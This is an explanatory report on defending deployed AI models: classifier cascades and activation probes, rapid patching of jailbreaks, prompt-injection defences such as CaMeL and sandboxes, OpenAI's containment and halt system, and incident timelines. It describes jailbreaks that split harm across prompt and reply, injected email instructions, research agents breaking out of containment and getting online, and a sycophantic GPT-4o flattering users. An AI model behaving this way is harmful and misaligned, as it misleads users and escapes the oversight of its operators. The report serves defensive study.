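In the original design, one classifier checked the user's prompt and another checked the model's reply, each without access to the other's text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploited this gap, in which the prompt and the reply each looked harmless alone. Changing the classifiers' thresholds could not fix this weakness.

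These attacks left the attacker with a much less capable model. On a test of PhD-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 49% under one attack of this type and 32.3% under another. Cunningham and colleagues were not much reassured by this, because the difference between the two attack scores suggests that other attacks could reduce the model's abilities less.

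Their first remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply in batches as the model writes it, along with the prompt. An existing input classifier worked well for this without special training. The researchers then paid people to attack both the old and new designs. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" whenever an attack got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons-related questions in at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The attackers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts against the old design and two in 226,000 against the new one. But the exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read every reply.

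In a two-stage cascade, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of traffic, to a stronger classifier that decides whether to block them. A false alarm at the first stage therefore wastes some computing power but doesn't cause a refusal. The cascade used less than a fifth as much computing power as the exchange classifier, although newer models and a more efficient pipeline accounted for a good part of the saving.

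### Activation probes

The next saving came from using work that the main model had already done. The activations at each layer carry information about the meaning of the text. A linear probe turns them into a score for harmfulness with one multiplication per activation and a sum:

score at token t = w · a(t) + b

Here a(t) is the list of activations at that token, w is a list of learned numbers of the same length, and b is a learned constant. A standard function converts the score into a probability. For Google's 27-billion-parameter open-weight model Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate four-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

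Training such a probe is harder than it looks from the formula, because the system has to block a harmful reply partway through, but the training labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations can share an innocent opening before one turns harmful. If training treated every token alike, the probe would learn to give that opening a middling score.

The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd word could not trigger a block. They also gave each position in the conversation a weight in training, according to its averaged score z(t):

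weight of token t = exp(z(t)) / sum of exp(z) over all tokens

In an invented conversation with only two positions, the innocent opening scores −3 and the harmful position scores 2. The opening gets 0.7% of the weight and the harmful position gets 99.3%, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless conversation, the same formula puts most of the weight on any confident false alarm, and training pushes that score down hard.

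On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, a probe on all of Claude Sonnet 4's layers missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. The probe also flagged more benign scientific requests than the classifier did. Combining the two worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers.

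In the finished system, a probe reads all the traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the second stage, where the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the external classifier's. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3. The final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. A threshold of 0 would let the reply through, and a threshold of −0.5 would block it.

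An older worry about cascades is that an attacker who makes the cheap first stage confident that a request is harmless will never face the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues raised it in their earlier study, where simple probes performed about as well as classifiers 2% of the main model's size, but nobody had yet attacked those probes directly. Anthropic now argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. The later study put a probe-based system in front of human attackers for an estimated 1,736 hours, and compared it with the earlier designs:

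| System | Computing cost relative to last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computational savings are the firmest result. Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold reduction compared with their own exchange classifier, the most computationally intensive of the four, but the reduction is about 29-fold compared with the last generation. Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1% to computation if it ran on Claude Opus 4 traffic. This matters for patchability because a company whose classifiers add only 1% has room to add another when a new kind of attack turns up.

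The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the system scored real traffic alongside the live service. This rate is 87% below the 0.38% reported for the original classifiers, though the two intermediate systems had slightly lower rates.

The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table, because the production system's rate is based on a single discovery. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average. They would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance if attempts were independent, which was not quite true. No attacker found a universal jailbreak against the production system that answered all eight questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The paid testers had found none against the cascade either, but experts outside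 the bounty programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Probes also lack some of the independence from the model that makes outside controls attractive. A developer who retrains the model must also retrain its probe, or at least recheck it, but can leave in place an external classifier that reads only text.

### Learning from a single attack

All of these systems are first designed around the attacks their developers could imagine. The important test of whether they can be patched is what happens when a new attack appears. Peng and colleagues built the benchmark RapidResponseBench to measure how much of a family of jailbreaks a defender can block after seeing only a few examples.

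The experiment used six published attack families: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Each family had three sets of attacks, each built on 100 harmful requests, with no request repeated across sets. The defender could learn from examples in the first set. The second set tested the patch against the same attack, and the third tested it against a variant the defender had not seen, to imitate attackers who adjust their method. The targets were GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, each behind Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta that screens prompts.

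A handful of examples is too little to train on, so the researchers multiplied them. They gave each observed jailbreak to another language model, which summarised its strategy and wrote new prompts in the same style about other harmful subjects. Peng and colleagues call this jailbreak proliferation, and they ran it 1,000 times per family. They then compared five ways to turn the material into a patch:

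| Patch | What the defender does | How it performed |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | Trains the input classifier further | Best on both test sets, with a minimal rise in refusals |
| Regex | Has a model write text patterns for a filter to match | Strong on the same attacks, much weaker on variants |
| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of prompts | Lost much of its effect on variants |
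| Guard few-shot | Shows the input classifier the five most similar known attacks | Held up better on variants than regex or embedding |
| Defence prompt | Adds protective wording to the user's prompt | Sometimes better on variants, but gained little from more generated examples |

Guard fine-tuning, given one example from each family of attacks, cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the same attacks and more than 15 on variants. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the patch, about four of the same attacks and 64 of the variants would have succeeded afterwards. The researchers set the classifier's threshold to keep the original system's refusal rate, so the drop didn't come simply from blocking more requests overall.

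Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Fine-tuning without them left an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of attack, while fine-tuning with all of them lowered it to about 1.3%. The size of the model that wrote the examples mattered less. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, and the improvement was uneven.

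The defence prompt is the closest of the five to a system-prompt patch. With no generated examples, it beat fine-tuning and regex. It barely improved as examples were added, and fine-tuning overtook it. An operator who has just received a report might therefore do well to add a sentence to the prompt at once, then replace that sentence with a retrained classifier when the data are ready. Peng and colleagues did not test that sequence.

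Peng and colleagues' experiment supports the claim that a quick patch can remove a whole class of attacks, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the attack variants themselves, in advance. A real attacker would probe the patched system and adjust, and the researchers warn that someone who knew the response method might design attacks to evade it. The patched system may also refuse harmless requests more often than the low measured rate suggests, because they tuned the guard on harmless WildChat conversations and measured refusals on the same collection.

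Anthropic's June 2026 patch for Fable 5, a classifier trained in response to one report, followed much the same pattern on a live product.

### When the first failure does the damage

Rapid response assumes somebody notices a successful jailbreak. In the benchmark, a judge model could identify harmful replies only after the system had sent them. Real operators have to find those replies among a vast number of ordinary ones, with help from bug bounties and outside researchers. Peng and colleagues think this works best if most people who discover a jailbreak are well-meaning and use methods similar to those of malicious users, so that the defender learns of an attack before someone exploits it.

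Even quick detection comes too late for some harms. Peng and colleagues warn that rapid response alone may be inadequate where one malicious output can directly cause substantial harm. It suits cases where each failure is minor or where an attacker needs a long series of exchanges. A serious cyberattack needs such a series, which gives the operator some chance to intervene, but a complete answer to one question about a pathogen gives no such chance, and a later patch can't undo it. How well rapid response works also depends heavily on whether attackers first try a jailbreak on trivial requests, which would give the defender some warning.

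Anthropic's handling of biology suggests a way to keep the flexibility without accepting that risk. The company blocked nearly everything at first and allowed more as the classifier improved. OpenAI describes a similar approach to cybersecurity for GPT-5.6, whose safeguards at launch blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, though users could retry on a less capable model. If a developer starts strict, most later updates loosen the control, so a slow update delays legitimate users and limits their access. Starting permissive means that updates have to tighten the control, and until they do, anyone who has found the way in can use the dangerous capability.

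## The case for hard limits on tools and permissions

An agent usually does harm through an action, such as sending a letter, paying an invoice or deleting a folder. Ordinary software has to carry out each of these actions, and people who favour hard limits want to put the controls in that software. Training and instructions make a harmful action less likely, and a classifier catches many of the remaining attempts. But an agent can't send mail if the software gives it no way to do so, whatever the model outputs.

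Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains why making attacks less likely to succeed is not enough. Catching 99% of injections may be a good result in machine learning, but Willison calls it a failing grade in application security because attackers will look for the 1% that the detector misses.

David C reaches the same position by arguing that developers can't fix prompt injection the way they fixed SQL injection. They can train a language model to prioritize instructions over data, mark the data, or scan it for attacks, but all three are attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data that the model lacks. David C therefore treats prompt injection as a "confused deputy" problem, in which someone without privileges gets a privileged program to act for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but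 a language model is "inherently confusable", so designers should assume some attacks will work and limit the damage they can do.

In the worst case, a successful injection lets the attacker do whatever they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. An engineer can estimate this worst case before release by reading the list of tools and imagining a stranger using them. David C suggests that if the operator can't tolerate the remaining risk, the job may not suit a language model.

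### Sandboxes, permissions and confirmation gates

A sandbox is an environment where the agent's code can reach only chosen files, programs and network addresses. A coding agent in a sandbox without a network connection may still write a bad script, but it can't upload the company's source code.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tests this on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office and banking tasks and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. The researchers ran an agent based on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in an isolated compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls what other programs can access). Attacks succeeded 46–49% of the time when the agent could call every function, and 6–7% of the time when the kernel allowed only the functions used in the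 benchmark's own solution to each task. The model and system prompt were the same, so the difference came from the permissions.

GPT-4o mini is far weaker than current models, which probably resist many of these attacks without help. The researchers also knew the right solution to each task before they granted permissions, whereas a real operator has to predict what a request will need. Least privilege also can't stop an attack that uses only the functions the task requires, such as sending money when the agent's task is to pay bills.

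David C recommends a stricter rule, taken from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The Atlas agent would then have been unable to write as the user after opening the attacker's email, so the chief executive would not have received a resignation letter. The rule would also have prevented the agent from answering a genuine email.

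Hard limits can also help operators detect attacks. Attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, and David C advises operators to log failed tool calls because they may reveal an attack early. If an agent suddenly tries to call a forbidden function, staff have something specific to investigate.

A confirmation gate in the harness holds an action until a person approves it. OpenAI also trains its models to ask for approval under a written policy, and they usually do. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions, 0.99 on high-stakes messages and 0.93 on general confirmations. GPT-5.5 had scored 1.00 on financial transactions, so trained behavior can get slightly worse from one model to the next. At 0.98, the model would mishandle about 20 in every 1,000 financial test cases, while a working gate would hold every transaction it covers.

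A person asked to approve an action can still approve the wrong one. People who have to approve every small step start to click yes without reading. Willison points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Approval therefore works best if the designer requires it only for a few actions that matter, such as payments and mail to strangers.

### CaMeL on one email task

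None of these limits separates the user's instructions from untrusted data. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, which separates the two outside the model. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model reads the user's request and plans the work, but never reads the emails or files involved. The quarantined model reads those but has no tools.

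Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted version of Python. The program fetches the latest email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends a reminder there. The privileged model has read only the user's request, so nothing in the inbox can have influenced the program.
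2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and tags it. The tags record where a value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns a value, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter marks that address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a security policy. This is a small function that examines the proposed tool call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". If the user's settings list the recipient as trusted, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask the user.

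Now suppose an attacker sent the latest email, and it contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox. The program has no step that forwards mail, and the quarantined model can't add one. The attacker might still get the quarantined model to return a false address. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that Willison's original design would then have sent the message to the attacker. CaMeL checks the address first and finds that it isn't on the trusted list.

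Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) state in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that the main guarantee is that the agent's tool calls stay within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches runs, as in "if the meeting is cancelled, send nothing", but can't add a branch. The security policies limit which data can go into each tool call.

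The guarantee does not prevent every harm. An injection can still make a summary false or replace Bob's address with that of another trusted contact. The privileged model can also write a program that does not do what the user asked, and the interpreter will run it unless a policy forbids one of its steps.

CaMeL resembles a parameterised query in one respect, since the commands are complete before the untrusted data arrive. This doesn't contradict David C, because both models are as easy to confuse as before. The surrounding code limits what a confused model can do.

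### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Accounts of CaMeL's cost differ widely. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its performance on AgentDojo tasks as comparable to that of other agents. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reports a much larger loss:

| System | Harmless tasks completed (of 97) | Tasks completed under attack (of 629) |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | 29 (30%) | 195 (31%) |
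| SecureClaw | 59 (61%) | 356 (57%) |

CaMeL let through none of the 629 attacks, the best result in the comparison, but it completed 30 fewer harmless tasks than SecureClaw, a gap of 31% of the set. SecureClaw's developers ran CaMeL through an adapter, which may have caused some of the failures, and they had an obvious interest in the result.

Estimates of how much performance CaMeL loses differ partly because of its security policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on the policy checks halves CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Without the checks, CaMeL still fixes the plan in advance but no longer restricts where the data go. A low estimate of the performance loss therefore means little unless the checks were on during the test.

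Planning ahead also rules out some requests. If a user says "do what Anna's email asks", the privileged model can't plan the steps because it isn't allowed to read the email. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) discusses a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this kind of loss. Their designs protect agents by preventing them from solving arbitrary tasks. SecureClaw keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each action after reading the previous result, and this flexibility may explain some of its advantage.

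This loss may shrink as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested an extended version of CaMeL with five models and found that the loss tended to be smaller for more capable models and was modest for the strongest. But users still have to write and maintain the policies, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge, and Willison, after two decades in application security, is nervous about any design that relies on ordinary users to do this.

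### A perfect score on known attacks

These losses may seem unnecessary if training can teach a model to ignore injected instructions. OpenAI's two injection tests give that objection real support. One used connectors to outside services, and the other used stronger attacks in search results and function calls.

| Model | Connectors | Search and function calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.649 | 0.423 |
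| GPT-5.2 | 0.971 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.998 | 0.697 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.000 | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.999 | 0.897 |

Users got this improvement without writing any policies or giving up any kind of task. It also protects them where permissions can't, for example against an injection meant to corrupt a summary.

A score of 1.000 shows that these particular attacks no longer work, or that they succeed at most once in 2,000 attempts, given rounding. This is useful because attackers can easily copy a published method. The score is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody had written when OpenAI built the test. The stronger attacks in the second column have largely the same format, yet Sol's score drops from 1.000 to 0.910, though the change of setting may also contribute.

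At 0.910, about one attack in 11 succeeds. If an agent met 20 such attacks, each with an independent 9% chance of success, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%. This isn't a forecast for ordinary browsing, since most web pages contain no attack, but it shows why a user might not want to give such an agent unrestricted access to a bank account.

OpenAI has added tests with its automated attacker, GPT-Red. These reveal more about unfamiliar attacks than a fixed list does, but GPT-Red controls only one message in each scenario, while an attacker on the open web may be able to plant several.

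Training and hard limits also make each other more useful. A model that rarely follows injected instructions triggers fewer false requests for approval, so users have more reason to read the ones they get. Hard limits in the harness reduce the damage from attacks that get past the training.

### Bugs in the harness

Hard limits are only as reliable as the code that enforces them, and Garby and colleagues found two flaws in CaMeL's tracking. One can leave a value marked as public even though it reveals a secret. The other can let a secret leak a little at a time through ordinary code outside the tracked part of the system. They argue that such a guarantee covers only the code that the tracking reaches.

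The researchers wrote their own harness so that a computer could check a proof of its information-flow rules, which gives a different kind of assurance from testing. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL running without its policy checks.

Designers sometimes weaken the rules to keep a system usable. FIDES, a system similar to CaMeL, has an optional exception for values with few possible settings, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. Garby and colleagues object that someone reviewing a run can't tell a harmless use of the exception from a leak.

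Combining secure parts can also produce an insecure whole. CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly use a central agent that gives work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that untrusted data from one agent can reach another as if it were the user's instruction. Each agent still follows its own rules, but the system as a whole loses CaMeL's security guarantee.

In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used it separately. The rate fell to 0.0% when the researchers gave the agents one channel for trusted instructions and another for untrusted data. The drop from 0.2% is small, but the change also restored CaMeL's security guarantee. It is a good example of a scaffolding patch because the researchers could identify the faulty connection and redesign it without retraining a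 model.

Such a patch also has to reach the computers that run the harness. Many coding agents run on the user's own machine, where the permission checks, sandbox and approval prompts are part of an installed program. If a flaw in that program lets a command run without approval, the vendor might fix it in a day, but each user stays exposed until their copy updates. Some companies delay updates to test them first, and some people leave an old version running for weeks.

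A retrained model or new classifier on the provider's servers also applies to old copies of the program, because they send their requests to the same servers. The provider can also respond to a client-side flaw by refusing requests from unsafe versions until users update, although this interrupts their work. This works only if the client reports its version accurately, and it fails if the user has connected the program to a different provider's model.

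### OpenAI's containment and the 35-second halt

OpenAI rebuilt much of its containment after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and described the changes that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI believes it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It therefore trains its frontier models without an internet connection, behind three barriers. A sandbox limits the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates each job from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers by trying to get through them.

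The company gives several reasons for being so strict at this stage. The models have not finished safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no person reviews individually. Research can also involve much larger groups of agents than public products do. OpenAI used 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

The balance changes as a model moves towards release:

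| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and testing in isolation | Containment and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff use it for real work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Customers use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

When staff start using a model for real work, it gains access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies less on containment from then on. The case for hard limits is therefore strongest where a model needs little access. A useful assistant needs a good deal of access, and a confused or misaligned model could misuse any permission it has.

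OpenAI also changed how it stops a model that gets past the barriers. On September 20, 2026, a research agent gained limited internet access. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful contact, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 and added blocks in two independent layers.

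OpenAI's new system, described in *Control Room*, halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how it works. A monitor or a staff member marks the job as stopped. Whenever a job needs more output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and blocks the request if it doesn't. OpenAI is trying to eliminate the delay, which comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent permission checks.

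The check happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher having written a working stop button. The system also fails closed, meaning that if Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers. The drawback is that a fault in Control Room can also stop legitimate research.

If the alert had automatically triggered the new halt, the agent in the September run would have had access for less than 13 minutes instead of about 162. If the halt had waited for the staff member to acknowledge the alert, the agent would have had access for just under 16 minutes. Almost all of the remaining time is detection, which a faster halt can't shorten. A halt also doesn't undo anything the agent has already done or repair the flaw it used.

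Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. OpenAI's public services run on a more centralised system with a separate way to take a model offline, so the 35-second figure doesn't apply to them.

### Where permission rules run out

Rules about single actions also work less well as agents run for longer. OpenAI notes that many controls block an action or ask the user to approve it, but that checking actions one by one no longer reveals the intent of a model that works alone for hours or days. A coding agent with permission to edit every file in a project could add a security hole through a series of ordinary-looking edits. A rule that blocked those edits would also stop the agent from doing its job.

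Permissions can't prevent harm that comes from the text of a reply, as with the question about growing a virus. The harness can block every reply or let them all through, but distinguishing a homework answer from weapons instructions requires a trained model or a classifier.

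## How quickly a fix reaches users

The case for keeping controls outside the weights rests largely on speed, but nobody in the RapidResponseBench experiment was working under time pressure. Better evidence comes from a few incidents in 2025 and 2026 for which companies or journalists published dates, and sometimes hours. These timelines show roughly what took up the time in each exposure window.

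### GPT-4o gets a new prompt, then its old weights

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Around 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

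The fault came from training, where OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked like an improvement. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's pre-launch review did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway, a decision it later called wrong. Staff watched usage and feedback for two days after the public rollout, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong.

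Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. Willison (2025) compared the two versions and showed that the old prompt instructed the model to match the user's "vibe", while the new one instructed it to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old instruction was not the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround, although an employee had earlier described the new prompt as an "antidote" to a system message with unintended effects. As with GPT-6.2's omissions, an instruction reduced a fault that came from training, in this case before anyone had fully worked out what went wrong.

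On Monday, OpenAI began replacing the new weights with the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems.

Users got the new prompt between three and four days after the rollout began, and the old weights after about five days. In both cases, most of the wait came before OpenAI recognised the problem. After that, the prompt took hours and the rollback about two days, so the prompt gave users a day or two of partial protection before the rollback.

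Two days is very fast for a change of weights, and it was possible because nobody had to train anything. The previous version already existed, and millions of people had used it. A rollback works only when a recent update caused the fault and the earlier version is acceptable. It can't remove a jailbreak that also works on the earlier version, and it discards whatever the update improved, which in this case included fresher data and changes to how the model used memory.

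### Grok's faults were easy to reverse and easy to introduce

Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had two serious faults in 2025 that were both caused and fixed by changes outside the model's weights. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt of the bot that replies to posts, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok started adding remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa to answers on unrelated subjects. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

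Users noticed Grok's strange replies, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that the problem lasted a few hours. xAI promised stricter review, began publishing Grok's prompts and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. xAI had already blamed an unauthorised prompt change for an incident that February (The Decoder, 2025).

The July fault came instead from an update to the code that feeds instructions to Grok. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, the update added outdated instructions that described Grok as unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct" and told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. By the next day, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and praising Hitler. According to xAI's account in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), staff saw the problem on the morning of July 8, and the update was live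 for 16 hours before they disabled the bot.

xAI switched the bot off to end users' exposure, then worked on the repair. It ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system at a time, and traced the behaviour to three lines of the added instructions. Staff then deleted the outdated code and restructured the system around it. A prompt is ordinary text, so engineers can find and delete the sentence causing a problem, which OpenAI could not do with GPT-4o's weights.

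Because scaffolding is easy to change, it is also easy to introduce a fault there. OpenAI's sycophantic update went through training, automated tests, expert trials and a trial with users, any of which could have stopped it, while the May change to Grok needed only one person with access. A company can require review of such changes, but this will slow repairs a little, and the measures xAI added in May did not prevent the July fault.

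xAI also changed Grok's prompts on purpose and often. The Decoder, reporting an analysis by the New York Times, says simple additions such as an instruction to be politically incorrect let the company shift Grok's answers quickly and cheaply. By July 11, its updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the newspaper's questions. On social topics such as abortion they still leaned left, so the prompts had changed the model's behaviour only in part.

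A few days later, xAI used the same method to fix Grok 4, its new model. Grok 4 searched the web when users asked for its surname and repeated an offensive meme about itself. It also looked up what Musk had said when users asked for its opinion. xAI changed the prompts and published the changes on July 15 (Willison, 2025). The tendency to search for such answers presumably remained in the weights and could return if someone removed the new wording.

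### Fable 5 goes offline after three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers found a way past the model's cybersecurity safeguards that same week and promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The flaw was therefore found at most two days after release, sooner than OpenAI detected the problem with GPT-4o.

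Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. Eastern call in which the government gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, without explaining the threat.

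The formal order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m., according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It used export controls, which limit the technology that can go to foreigners, to bar every foreign national from both models. US rules treat giving a foreigner access inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, and by about 10 p.m. it had suspended both models for everyone.

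The suspension protected users everywhere within five hours of the order, at least as thoroughly as any classifier or prompt could have. Like OpenAI's 35-second halt for research jobs, it stopped the model without repairing it. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and nearly all of them lost a product they were using lawfully.

Strictly speaking, the exposure window for Fable closed after a little over three days. Legitimate users waited another 19 days to get the model back.

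A 90-minute deadline also rules out most kinds of patch. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in that time. It could have made the existing classifier block at a lower score, or sent every cybersecurity request to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, but either change would have blocked a lot of harmless work along with the reported technique.

### Two readings of how serious the flaw was

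Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. On June 12 it called the flaw narrow and said the demonstration it had reviewed identified a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. On June 30 it added that in one case Fable had also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

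Officials took a much more serious view. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that a "highly credible" partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the strongest version, that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything and said officials had given the company no details.

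Anthropic's defence was about what the jailbreak let people do, but much of the government's complaint was about how the company had responded. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the controls would never have been imposed if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. On that view, even a modest flaw calls for quick action when the model behind the safeguards is unusually dangerous, because nobody can be sure in the first few hours how far the technique extends.

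Outside experts mostly supported Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, said the researchers behind Amazon's findings had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. Anthropic had brought her in to assess the findings, so her opinion was not wholly independent. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, concluded after speaking to technical staff involved that the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reports that Stamos organised an open letter against the restrictions, which nearly 150 security leaders signed.

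The government offered little technical evidence in reply. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks" of the model's spread. When asked who had made that evaluation, he named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart of UK AISI (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government's own testers had few complaints about the safeguards that prompted the order.

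The public evidence so far favours Anthropic's reading of the jailbreak. The most relevant test is the comparison with weaker models, although Anthropic ran it. The test doesn't settle whether the company should have paused access while it checked.

### How much of the wait was engineering

Anthropic has given no date for when it finished the retrained classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Other events narrow the range:

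| Date | Days since the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | 0 | Export controls; Anthropic suspends both models |
| June 14 | 2 | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington to meet officials |
| June 16 | 4 | Talks reach an impasse |
| June 26 | 14 | Commerce allows Mythos 5 to return to some US organisations |
| June 29 | 17 | The Pentagon and the National Security Agency have yet to approve Fable's return |
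| June 30 | 18 | Commerce withdraws the controls |
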